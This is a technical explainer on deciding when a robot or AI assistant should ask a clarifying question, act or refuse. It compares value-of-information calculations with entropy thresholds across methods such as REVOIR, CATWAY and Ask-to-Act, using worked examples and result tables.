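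Even an informative answer may not change what the robot does next. If someone is making one of four smoothies, the robot can fetch the blender without knowing the flavour. BALI may ask about the flavour straight away, because it measures uncertainty about the goal. KnowNo would probably fetch the blender, since the language model would give that action a high score whatever the flavour. But KnowNo can ask pointless questions too. If a user wants a cola and doesn't mind which, the model may score the Coke at 0.48 and the Pepsi at 0.47. Both are likely to pass the threshold, so the robot asks the user to choose.

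Neither rule accounts for how bad a mistake would be. With an interruption cost of 0.5, a robot using BALI's rule would ask whether the user wants pudding or cream buns if it thought both equally likely. It would not ask before microwaving a bowl that it is 95 percent sure is safe, because the normalised entropy is then only 0.29. A robot using KnowNo, with the threshold of 0.30 from the earlier example, would do the same. At that level of confidence, either robot would microwave an unsafe bowl about one time in twenty.

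## Asking when the answer is worth more than the question costs

Suppose heating the food is worth 1 point and microwaving an unsafe bowl loses 20. A robot that is 95 percent sure the bowl is safe would lose 0.05 points on average by going ahead, so it would do better to leave the food cold, which scores 0. With a reliable answer, it would heat the food only when the bowl is safe, for an average of 0.95 points. The answer is therefore worth 0.95 points, and the robot should ask unless being asked is worse for the user than losing that much. If the wrong bowl only heated unevenly and lost 0.25 points, the answer would be worth about 0.01 points, even though the robot would be just as uncertain.

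### The value of an answer

Ronald Howard set out this calculation in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The assistant works out the expected score of its best action now. It then works out its best action after each possible answer, and averages those scores by how likely each answer is. The value of information is the difference:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b_y) \;-\; \max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b)$$

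Here $q$ is a question, $y$ a possible answer, $b$ the current belief, $b_y$ the belief after that answer, and $\mathrm{EU}$ the expected score of an action. If the question costs the user $c$, the assistant should ask when

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) > c$$

In the snack task, where a wanted item earns 0.5 points and a wrong one loses 0.25, fetching an item that has a probability $p$ of being wanted has an expected score of $0.75p - 0.25$. As before, this pays only when $p$ is above one in three. An assistant that asks "Do you want the chips?" and gets a truthful answer fetches them only after a yes, for an expected score of $0.5p$. The answer is therefore worth

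- $0.5p$ when $p$ is below one in three, because the assistant would otherwise have left the chips;
- $0.25(1-p)$ when $p$ is above one in three, because the assistant would otherwise have fetched them.

When the probability $p$ that the user wants the chips is 0.2, the answer is worth 0.10 points, because there is a one-in-five chance that it gains a wanted item worth half a point. At $p = 0.8$ the answer is worth only 0.05 points, because there is a one-in-five chance that it prevents a wrong delivery, which would lose a quarter of a point. If asking a question deducts 0.07 points, the assistant should ask at $p = 0.2$ and fetch the chips without asking at $p = 0.8$. An entropy threshold can't produce that behaviour, because the entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases. The answer is worth most at $p = 1/3$, where fetching and not fetching have the same expected score, whereas entropy peaks at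 $p = 1/2$.

Unreliable answers are worth less, sometimes much less. Suppose the user's yes or no is right only 90 percent of the time, perhaps because the kitchen is noisy. The answer's value falls from 0.10 to 0.07 at $p = 0.2$ and from 0.05 to 0.005 at $p = 0.8$. At $p = 0.8$ the assistant already has good reason to fetch the chips, so it gains almost nothing from a no that may be a mistake.

If asking carries no penalty, an answer can't lower the expected score of an assistant that calculates correctly, because the assistant can ignore it. Asking has no benefit if every possible answer leads to the same action. In the smoothie example, the robot needs the blender whatever the flavour, so learning the flavour wouldn't change whether it gets the blender.

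### Three choices and two thresholds

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied expected utility to the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. It describes LookOut, a system that recognised what a user intended and decided when to hold a dialogue, when to step in and when to act. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility according to whether the user had the goal and what the program did. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user has the goal is below a lower threshold, act if it is above a higher one, and open a dialogue if it is in between.

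Both thresholds follow from the snack example. With a question cost of $c$, asking is the best choice when

$$2c < p < 1 - 4c$$

If the penalty for asking is 0.05 points, the assistant should ignore the chips when the probability that the user wants them is below 10 percent, ask when it is between 10 and 80 percent, and fetch them when it is above 80 percent. If the penalty doubles to 0.10, the range for asking shrinks to between 20 and 60 percent. Above a penalty of one-sixth of a point, the assistant should never ask. Both ranges are centred below 50 percent because failing to bring a wanted item loses more points than bringing an unwanted one.

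The utilities can vary with the situation. Horvitz noted that the harm of an unwanted action can depend on what the user is paying attention to and on how much of the screen the program takes up. For a household robot, the harm might depend on whether the user is on the phone and whether the robot is standing in the doorway.

### REVOIR: simulating the answer first

The snack calculation is easy because it has only two answers and two actions. For a request like "prepare an omelet", nobody can list every preference, question and way to cook. REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to approximate each part of the calculation. The version for answering ambiguous questions works as follows.

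1. The model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores into weights that sum to one.
2. The model drafts an action based on this belief and rates how well the draft would serve a user with each intention. The weighted average estimates the value of acting now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question, it simulates one answer per hypothesis, updates the belief, drafts a new action and rates it.
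4. The program subtracts the costs and compares the best question with the draft action. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

As a made-up example, suppose an assistant making an omelette thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the user avoids dairy. Ordinary milk would satisfy 40 percent of the user's preferences if they avoid dairy and 90 percent if they don't. Oat milk would satisfy 80 percent and 70 percent, respectively. If the assistant acts without asking, it should choose ordinary milk, which would satisfy an expected 75 percent of the user's preferences. If it asks about dairy first, it can choose the better milk for that user, which raises the expected figure to 87 percent. The question is therefore worth 12 percentage points, which the assistant can compare directly with the cost of asking.

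The estimate uses the model's ratings in place of real outcomes, so it is only as accurate as the model's idea of what would satisfy the user. The assistant also has to use the answer. Learning that the user avoids dairy doesn't help if the assistant drafts the same omelette anyway. In the question-answering version, REVOIR drafts only one action per belief, so a poor draft can make a useful question seem useless.

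### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Most rules for asking treat the assistant's action as the end of the matter. At home, though, a user who gets the wrong snack can say so, and the assistant can go back to the kitchen. REVOIR includes this possibility in the value of acting:

$$V_{\text{act}} = R_{\text{now}} + P_{\text{cor}}\,(R_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{cor}})$$

Here $R_{\text{now}}$ is the expected reward of the first attempt, $P_{\text{cor}}$ is the chance that the user corrects it, $R_{\text{after}}$ is the expected reward of the second attempt, and $c_{\text{cor}}$ is the cost to the user of making the correction. In the question-answering version, the program sets $P_{\text{cor}}$ to one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis. If that weight is 0.7, the program sets $P_{\text{cor}}$ to 0.3.

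A question costs the user something every time, but a correction costs something only when the first attempt was wrong. Suppose a correction fully repairs the mistake. Let $k$ be its total cost, including the wasted trip, and let $p$ be the chance that the first attempt is right. Acting first is better when

$$(1-p)\,k < c$$

Suppose the assistant loses 0.05 points for asking a question and $k = 0.10$ points for having to be corrected. If it is 60 percent sure that the user wants the chips, acting first loses an expected 0.04 points, so it should bring them without asking, even though it will be wrong two times in five. If it is 40 percent sure, acting first loses an expected 0.06 points, so it should ask. For the eggs fried in butter, $k$ includes a ruined breakfast, so asking is better at almost any level of confidence.

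This reasoning depends on the user noticing the mistake and mentioning it. A simulated user does both reliably, but a polite guest may eat the pudding without complaint. The assistant would then record a success and be more likely to bring pudding next time.

### Comparison with entropy rules

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with entropy rules on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions rather than household tasks. One comparison method kept REVOIR's planner but rewarded it for reducing entropy instead of for giving a good answer. Another used the same kind of belief and asked questions until the belief's entropy fell below a tuned threshold. ReAct, a common prompting method, has the model reason in steps and decide for itself whether to ask or answer.

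The table below gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. REVOIR and the entropy-reducing planner both ran with the tightest limits on message length. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Correctness | Questions + corrections when the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| Same planner, rewarded for reducing entropy | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
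| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |

REVOIR interrupted the user much less than the entropy threshold and gave slightly better answers. With this small model, it asked fewer questions than ReAct but didn't beat it on correctness. With a larger version of the model and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave more correct answers than every form of ReAct when the answer was final. The entropy rules gave nearly as many correct answers, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

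The entropy threshold's 9.9 questions, out of a maximum of ten, are hard to explain. The threshold for correctable answers required less certainty than the one for final answers (0.45 against 0.65), so it should have led to fewer questions. It is safer to judge the entropy rules by the results for final answers.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, as the theory predicts. Its total number of interruptions also fell at the more generous limits on message length, from 5.6 to 3.9 in one case. At the tightest limit the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that it fell. For the entropy-reducing planner, the total rose from 2.0 to 3.6.

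More reasoning effort didn't replace the calculation. It made GPT-5.4-mini ask for fewer clarifications and improved its answers only slightly and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model spent the extra computation on writing a better answer rather than checking its interpretation of the question. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

When a question about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* didn't specify the version, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions instead of asking which one the user meant. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than all the methods that asked questions, because the scoring did not penalise extra material on the topic. The equivalent for a household robot is to bring all ten snacks, which a penalty for each wrong item rules out. This difference is a reason to be careful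 about applying results from text conversations to a robot.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a less helpful simulated user, who dismissed one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't include such replies, but REVOIR still gave more correct answers than the other methods when the answer was final, with both sizes of Llama.

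### The household test

On the cooking tasks of the ADAPT benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of preferences for users it had seen in examples and 56.0 percent for new users. The benchmark team's policy, which was fine-tuned to ask questions, satisfied about 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Seen users | New users | Questions per task |
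|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| REVOIR, whole sets, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, whole sets, with examples | 49.5% | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |

The versions differ in how they represent the belief. In the "whole sets" version, each hypothesis is a complete list of preferences. REVOIR kept six such lists at a time. Ten possible preferences can make 1,024 lists, so the right one is unlikely to be among the six. The "separate preferences" version gives each preference its own probability.

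This choice mattered more than the rule for asking. With whole sets and no examples, REVOIR weighed the value of every question and did no better than ordinary prompting. Switching to separate preferences added about 16 points with almost the same number of questions. Adding a value-of-information rule to an assistant with a poor belief is therefore likely to help little. However, separate probabilities can't directly represent links between preferences, such as that someone who avoids milk probably avoids butter too.

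The result for new users better indicates how the method would perform in another home. For seen users, the examples in the prompt included the user's own profile, so part of the task was to recognise it. The score for new users varied more across the four test splits, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

These results show little about how REVOIR balances the benefit of asking against the user's patience. To match earlier methods that did not penalize questions, the researchers set a penalty of only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, so a question was worth asking if it was expected to raise satisfaction by 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR stopped after about two questions because it estimated that another would gain nothing, rather than to spare the user. That estimate was probably too low, since an assistant that knew the preferences in advance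 satisfied 65.5 percent of them.

REVOIR can stop asking too early, partly because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose a user wants one of eight equally likely snacks, and the scoring is as before. A yes/no question that halves the list leaves four items at 25 percent each, which is still too low to justify fetching any of them. The first answer has no value by itself, so an assistant that looks one question ahead asks nothing and brings nothing. Three such questions would identify the snack and earn 0.5 points, well above the 0.09 lost if each question has a penalty of 0.03. An open question, such as "What would you like?", avoids the problem when the user can answer it.

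REVOIR also asks all its questions before it starts cooking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that this puts it at a disadvantage to methods that can ask along the way. In a real kitchen, a robot might open the fridge and find only oat milk, making its question about dairy unnecessary, or find two kinds of cheese and need to ask a new question. The users were all simulated, so the results don't show whether real people would mind answering two questions before breakfast.

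### Different stakes at the same price

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a similar method adjusts to how much is at stake. It used four tasks, none involving a robot. The assistant earned 1 point for identifying an animal from 100 possibilities and 10 points for identifying a patient's condition from 15. In the other two tasks, it had to choose a flight that suited a user's past choices and shop online from a request with details removed.

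The language model assigns a probability to each possibility, proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how a user would answer under each possibility. It then estimates how each answer would change the probabilities. The program asks the best question if its expected gain in reward is greater than a fixed penalty for asking. The builder has to supply the rewards and the penalty, but doesn't have to tune a confidence threshold.

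When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from asking 8.5 questions about animals to 4.2, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 about diagnoses. This is the right pattern, since a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct answer about an animal. GPT-4.1 barely changed, asking 11.8 questions about animals at the lower penalty and 11.5 at the higher one.

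Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They also varied the cost of a question for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

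The paper's headline figure is the largest advantage, 1.36 points. But its fuller table for the same model, tasks and cost gives 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for the best alternative, an advantage of only 0.26. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40, slightly better than the method's 14.14.

At a cost of 0.20, the method scored below zero, which means that it overestimated what its questions were worth. An assistant with accurate estimates would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it would do at least as well as one that never asks.

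The animal game shows how large the overestimate could be. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess has a 1 percent chance of being right. An answer of "yes", "no" or "maybe" can at most triple that chance on average, so the first question is worth at most 0.02 points. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the method valued its first question at 0.26. The model must have given a few animals far too much probability, or its probabilities before and after the answer must have been inconsistent. The error probably helped in this game, because an accurate calculation that looked only one step ahead would have stopped the questions at once. But someone building a kitchen assistant can't rely on an overestimate to make up for the short lookahead.

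### Refusing as a third option

Some instructions call for neither action nor a question. A robot that has no way to reach the roof should say so, and a robot that receives an order to put bleach in the soup should refuse. CATWAY, the method of Derner, chooses between carrying out an instruction, asking about it and refusing it. It considers four possible conditions, and a table of losses says how bad each choice would be in each condition:

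| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each condition and picks the choice with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the instruction is either clear, with probability $p$, or ambiguous. Carrying it out has an expected loss of $5(1-p)$, and asking has an expected loss of $p$. Carrying it out is better when

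$$5(1-p) < p, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{6}$$

If the alternative is that the instruction is unsafe, carrying it out has an expected loss of $20(1-p)$, and asking has an expected loss of $p + 2(1-p)$. Carrying it out is then better when

$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{18}{19}$$

Before acting, the robot therefore needs to be more than 83 percent sure that the instruction is clear when the risk is a misunderstanding, and almost 95 percent sure when the risk is harm. If an instruction may be unsafe, the robot refuses when the probability that it is clear falls below 40 percent, and asks when the probability is between the 40 percent and almost 95 percent thresholds. If an instruction may be ambiguous but not unsafe, the robot never refuses, because asking is always better than refusing.

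With all four conditions in play, the robot carries out an instruction when

$$p_{\text{clear}} > 5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}} + 2\,p_{\text{impossible}} + 18\,p_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Suppose two instructions are each 90 percent likely to be clear. The first has an 8 percent chance of being ambiguous and a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, so the right side is 0.76 and the robot goes ahead. The second has a 6 percent chance of being ambiguous and a 4 percent chance of being unsafe, so the right side is 1.02 and the robot asks. A single confidence threshold would treat the two instructions the same.

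The 2-point penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction accounts for both the user's time and the risk that the user says "yes, go ahead" and persuades the robot to do something dangerous. It corresponds to 1 point for the question plus a 1-in-20 chance that the robot then causes a 20-point loss.

### Where CATWAY's probabilities come from, and how it did

The rule needs probabilities that are neither too confident nor too cautious. One source of probabilities is Derner's vote, in which the same model answers ten times, here on which condition applies. When all ten answers are "clear", the program still leaves a little probability for each of the other conditions, and that amount determines whether the robot asks. If it leaves 3.4 percent for each, the clear condition has 89.7 percent, which exceeds the 0.86 on the right side of the inequality, so the robot goes ahead. If it leaves 4.2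 percent for each, the right side rises to 1.04 and the robot asks. With such a rule, two of the six model set-ups never carried out a clear instruction immediately, because even ten votes for "clear" did not meet the threshold.

CATWAY avoids this by also having the model rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky the instruction is. A logistic regression fitted on the labelled household instructions combines the ratings with the votes. Each decision takes 11 calls to the model. CATWAY-Lite takes two, because it replaces the ten votes with a single set of probabilities from the model.

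Besides the factory and delivery instructions, Derner tested the methods on new household instructions and on smart-home navigation instructions from other researchers. The table gives the average loss per instruction across the six set-ups, so lower is better. The conformal rule is Derner's version of KnowNo.

| Method | Calls | Household | Factory and delivery | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
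| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Conformal rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt without the losses | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY did clearly better than both prompts on household instructions but, unlike them, it had learned from labelled examples. The conformal rule did about as well as CATWAY on the navigation instructions and in the factory and delivery tests. Stating the losses in the prompt removed much of the disadvantage with a fraction of the computation. Outside the household, this prompt's results did not differ significantly from CATWAY's for four of the six set-ups.

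With CATWAY, none of the six set-ups carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions, even after a scripted person replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." With the prompt that states the losses, they carried out five over the same 852 decisions. These numbers are too small to prove a difference in safety. CATWAY's caution also meant that the set-ups carried out only 72 percent of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92 percent with the prompt that omits the losses.

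Derner planned the loss table before scoring the tests. But he defined the 120 variants, and the rule for selecting CATWAY from among them, after seeing test results. The selection used only calibration data, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that the test results influenced the choice. No robot carried out the instructions, so the results only cover decisions about written text.

### Setting the costs

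All these methods need someone to decide how many points to deduct for a question. REVOIR lets users set this penalty by choosing how many words they are willing to read and write in each message. A message within the limit has no penalty, and the penalty rises to 1 as the message reaches twice that length. This penalises a long question but not a long series of short ones. Dong and colleagues deduct the same amount for every question, although the tenth is presumably more annoying than the first. In CATWAY, the operator fills in the table and can change it later without refitting the probabilities.

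Most people can't say what a question is worth in points, but they may be able to say how many needless questions they would accept to avoid one mistake. In CATWAY's table, that number is five for a misunderstanding. A builder can also infer the ratio from a robot's behaviour. A robot that acts on an instruction only when it is over 90 percent sure behaves as if a mistake were nine times as bad as a needless question, since 0.9 divided by 0.1 is 9. If that ratio seems wrong for a mistake like spilling cereal, the robot's penalty for that mistake is wrong too.

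The person who answers the assistant's questions may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. For example, a teenager in a hurry might tell the assistant to weigh interruptions very heavily in a kitchen shared with someone who has a nut allergy. It seems sensible to let users decide how heavily the assistant weighs interrupting them, but not let them change how heavily it weighs serious harm.

A moderate error in the assistant's estimate of a question's cost does limited damage. Suppose a question costs the user 0.10 points, but the assistant assumes 0.02. In the snack example, it will ask even when it is 90 percent sure about the chips. The answer is then worth 0.025 points, so the user loses 0.075 by being asked. In general, the loss from one such decision can't exceed the error in the estimate, here 0.08, but the losses add up if the assistant asks often.

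Misjudging the harm of a mistake can be much worse than misjudging the penalty for asking. Suppose the assistant assumes that bringing a wrong cupcake loses 0.25 points, but this one contains nuts and would lose 5. At 80 percent confidence the assistant brings the cupcake, for a true expected score of −0.6. Asking first would have scored 0.4 minus the penalty for asking, a difference of nearly a point. A builder with limited time should therefore list the serious mistakes rather than refine the penalty for asking.

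Users will have to correct an assistant often if its penalty for asking is too high, and will keep confirming what it was about to do anyway if the penalty is too low. Overconfident probabilities also lead to corrections, and overcautious ones to needless questions, so the builder should check the probabilities before changing the penalties. Derner suggests monitoring how often users confirm an instruction unchanged, though he hasn't tested this as a warning sign beyond his own models. A high confirmation rate may still be correct when the risk is serious. With CATWAY's losses, a robot that is 94 percent sure an instruction is safe should still ask, even though the user will tell it to go ahead 94 times out of 100.

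## Training an assistant to ask few and useful questions

Calculating a question's value takes time, and the user has to wait. With five hypotheses and five questions, REVOIR simulates 25 answers in a single turn. It still looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that exact planning over a whole conversation is intractable. With training, most of the computation happens before the robot enters the home. The trained model then reads what has happened so far and directly produces an action or a question.

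Prompting a model to ask when it needs to is just as quick but works badly. On the breakfast tasks of the ADAPT benchmark, Patel and colleagues found that prompted models asked about the same number of questions regardless of how many preferences the user had. On average, they asked two or three fewer questions than there were preferences that applied.

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy that lets an existing robot agent request help from an expert and learns to balance the agent's performance against the amount of help. But the expert supplied the next action, so the agent never had to work out which question would reveal what someone wanted.

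### Looking for the right cup

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot to choose what to ask and when. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a user says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" and means one particular green cup. The home contains two red cups, a white one and two green ones, some on the kitchen counter and some on a table. The request is ambiguous rather than vague, so a different cup won't do.

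The robot starts at a random place in an unfamiliar home and sees only what its camera shows, so it has to look around before it can know that there are several cups. At each step it either asks a question or picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up an apple. The simulator carries out the skills, so the task tests the robot's decisions and not its grip.

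The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, location, and size. A language model that knows the target answers them.

Which question is useful depends on what the robot has found. If four cups of different colours are all on one table, "Is it on the table?" is useless, because the answer is yes whichever cup the user wants. Asking about one colour at a time takes 2.25 questions on average and three at most. If two of the cups are on the counter instead, asking about the place leaves two cups, and asking about the colour of one of them identifies the right cup, so two questions are always enough. A robot that starts asking before it has seen the counter can't take advantage of this.

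Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the robot in 63 simulated homes and ran two sets of tests in 20 others. The "new scenes" tests use unfamiliar layouts or objects but the same kinds of ambiguity as in training. The "new tasks" tests also require more questions than in training. For example, the robot might have to tell apart two objects of different colours in training, and three or four in the new tasks.

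### What the reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high one. The reward at each step of Ask-to-Act is

$$r_t = 10\cdot 1_{\text{success}} + 2.5\cdot 1_{\text{subgoal}} + r_q\cdot 1_{\text{useful}} - 0.05\cdot 1_{\text{over budget}} - 0.01$$

Each $1$ stands for one if the condition holds at that step and zero otherwise. The terms work as follows.

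- The robot earns 10 points when it completes the task.
- It earns 2.5 points for each subgoal, such as finding the cups, picking up the right one, or reaching the coffee table.
- Useful questions earn 1 point in total. If the task requires at least $K$ questions, each of the first $K$ useful ones earns $1/K$, and later ones earn nothing.
- Each question beyond the budget loses 0.05 points. The budget is normally $K$.
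- Every step loses 0.01 points, which encourages the robot to finish quickly.

A language model, Llama-3, generates the subgoals and useful sequences of questions from a full description of the home and the target. The robot never sees this description. Because the robot can ask only three kinds of question, the researchers could prepare the subgoals and question sequences before training instead of running a second language model throughout 50 million training steps.

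Suppose a task has four subgoals and requires two questions, and the robot completes it in 20 steps with five questions. It earns 10 points for success, 10 for the subgoals and 1 for the useful questions. It loses 0.15 for going over its question budget and 0.20 for time, so its total is 20.65. The three unnecessary questions, including the time they took, lowered its score by 0.18 points, or less than 1 percent.

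With a penalty this small, almost any question is worth asking. Suppose the robot has found the cups and is 50 percent sure which one the user wants, and that 17.5 points (three subgoals and the success bonus) depend on picking the right one. A question over budget loses 0.05 points, plus 0.01 for the step. It also delays later rewards, which training discounts by 1 percent per step, losing about another 0.09. The total loss is 0.15 points, so the question is worth asking if it raises the chance of picking the right cup by one percentage point. A wrong cup therefore loses more than 100 times as many points as a needless question, whereas in CATWAY's loss table a misunderstanding is only five times as bad.

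Long questions also cause the problem that KnowNo avoided with multiple-choice letters, because the model assigns lower probabilities to longer outputs. If every token (a word or piece of a word) has a 90 percent probability, a three-token action has a probability of 73 percent and a ten-token question only 35 percent. Ramrakhya and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens, which puts both the action and the question at 90 percent, and found that this made training more stable.

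### How well the robot learned to ask

Ramrakhya and colleagues measured success together with two figures for the questions. The efficiency score of one attempt is

$$\frac{1_{\text{success}}}{1 + |q_{\text{rel}} - K| + q_{\text{irr}}}$$

where $q_{\text{rel}}$ is the number of relevant questions and $q_{\text{irr}}$ the number of irrelevant or redundant ones. If a task requires two questions, a robot that succeeds with two relevant ones scores 1. With one redundant question as well it scores 0.5, and with three it scores 0.25. A robot that succeeds with one question too few also scores 0.5, even if it simply guessed well, and a failed attempt scores 0.

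The question ratio is the total number of questions divided by the minimum:

$$\frac{q_{\text{rel}} + q_{\text{irr}}}{K}$$

Unlike the efficiency score, this ratio also counts the questions in failed attempts.

The trained model is a version of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, with only half a billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to copy about 40,000 successful demonstrations (supervised training). They also prompted GPT-4o with either camera images or an error-free written list of objects and their locations. The table shows the results from the April 2025 version of the paper, with success and efficiency in percent.

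| Method | Success (new scenes / new tasks) | Efficiency score | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 89.8 / 65.2 | 63.2 / 32.4 | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| Supervised training | 48.2 / 34.1 | 46.9 / 26.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2 / 19.8 | 20.1 / 12.5 | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, list of objects seen so far, with examples | 61.8 / 49.2 | 46.9 / 32.2 | 3.2 / 2.2 |
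| GPT-4o, full list of objects, with examples | 96.2 / 94.7 | 49.7 / 35.6 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, subgoal reward only | 34.9 / 16.5 | 30.7 / 6.9 | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, success reward only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no questions allowed | 33.7 / 22.4 | 25.7 / 9.2 | 0 / 0 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by 42 percentage points in new scenes and 31 on new tasks. It beat GPT-4o with a list of what it had seen, the best method that also had to explore, by 28 points in new scenes and 16 on new tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 19.1 to 40.3 points, which doesn't match either comparison.

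Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that the supervised robot did worse because it asked too little. That fits the results on new tasks, where it asked 0.8 times the minimum number of questions, but in new scenes it asked 1.5 times the minimum and still failed more than half the time. The demonstrations may partly explain this. The program that produced them looked at every surface before asking anything, and the researchers kept only its successes, so the robot had few examples of recovering from a mistake. The robot that learned by trial and error made its own mistakes during training and had far more experience.

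The robot learned nothing when it was rewarded only for success, presumably because it almost never succeeded by chance. Choosing four particular skills in a row at random from 116 would work about once in 180 million tries. A pretrained model chooses better than random, but evidently it still succeeded too rarely to learn from the reward.

The subgoal reward taught the robot to move objects but not to ask well. In new scenes, the robot trained with this reward asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions, more than any other method, and succeeded about as often as the robot that could not ask at all. A program that picked one of the matching objects at random and delivered it perfectly succeeded slightly more often than either, 37.3 percent of the time.

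The improvement from 34.9 to 89.8 percent may not be due entirely to the reward for useful questions, because the simpler reward also left out the subgoals for exploring and gave credit only for steps that involved the right object. A robot that hasn't looked around can't ask a sensible question, so exploration may explain a good part of the gain. Removing only the question term would have shown how much that term contributed.

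GPT-4o's results also suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the cups. With a full list of objects and a few examples, it succeeded about 95 percent of the time without training. When it had to explore, its success rate fell by 34 points in new scenes and 45 on new tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might well do better from the camera images.

### Still asking more than necessary

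The robot trained with the full reward still asked about 2.5 times as many questions as it needed to, and the extra questions were spread unevenly across tasks. In new scenes the ratio was 2.6, which means at least 1.6 extra questions per task on average. A robot that always asked 1.6 too many would average a score below 0.4 on the tasks it completed, but this one averaged 0.70 (63.2 divided by 89.8). It must therefore have stayed within one question of the minimum on more than half of the tasks it completed, and asked far too many on others.

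On new tasks, the trained robot scored 32.4 for efficiency, almost the same as the 32.2 scored by GPT-4o with a list of objects seen so far. The robot completed more tasks, but averaged 0.50 on those it completed, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o. So training produced more correct deliveries without making the questioning more efficient. The robot's score is still an achievement for a very small model working from camera images, since GPT-4o scored only 12.5 when it had to use them too.

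The paper reports an efficiency score of 25.7 for a robot that asks no questions, which is higher than the formula allows if every task requires at least one question. Such a robot can score at most 0.5 on each success, so with 33.7 percent success its average could not exceed 16.9. Small differences in efficiency therefore deserve less trust than the success rates.

### Giving the robot a larger budget

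Some users would accept more questions in return for fewer mistakes. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested this trade-off by training separate robots with budgets of $K$, $K+1$, $K+2$ and $K+4$ questions. Each robot received a penalty only for questions beyond its budget, and the reward for useful questions stayed the same. Robots with larger budgets succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to the minimum.

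The budget experiment gives clearer evidence than a comparison of one robot's short and long conversations. Every robot in the experiment gets the same tasks, so their difficulty can't explain why robots with larger budgets did better. In the comparison of one robot's conversations on the new tasks, the success rate fell as the number of questions rose from one to ten, then rose again between ten and fifteen. The robot more likely asked more questions when the task was hard or when it was already confused than did worse because of the questions.

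The robots could exceed their "budget" of questions. The first robot's budget was the minimum number of questions, and it routinely asked more because the penalty was so small. The experiment only eased the penalty for extra questions, so the results from the four robots don't show how much success falls when the penalty rises from 0.05 to, say, 1 point. A builder whose users dislike interruptions would want to know this.

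This kind of budget also requires knowing $K$. The simulator can count the cups in advance, but a real robot can't determine how many questions a request will need until it has looked around.

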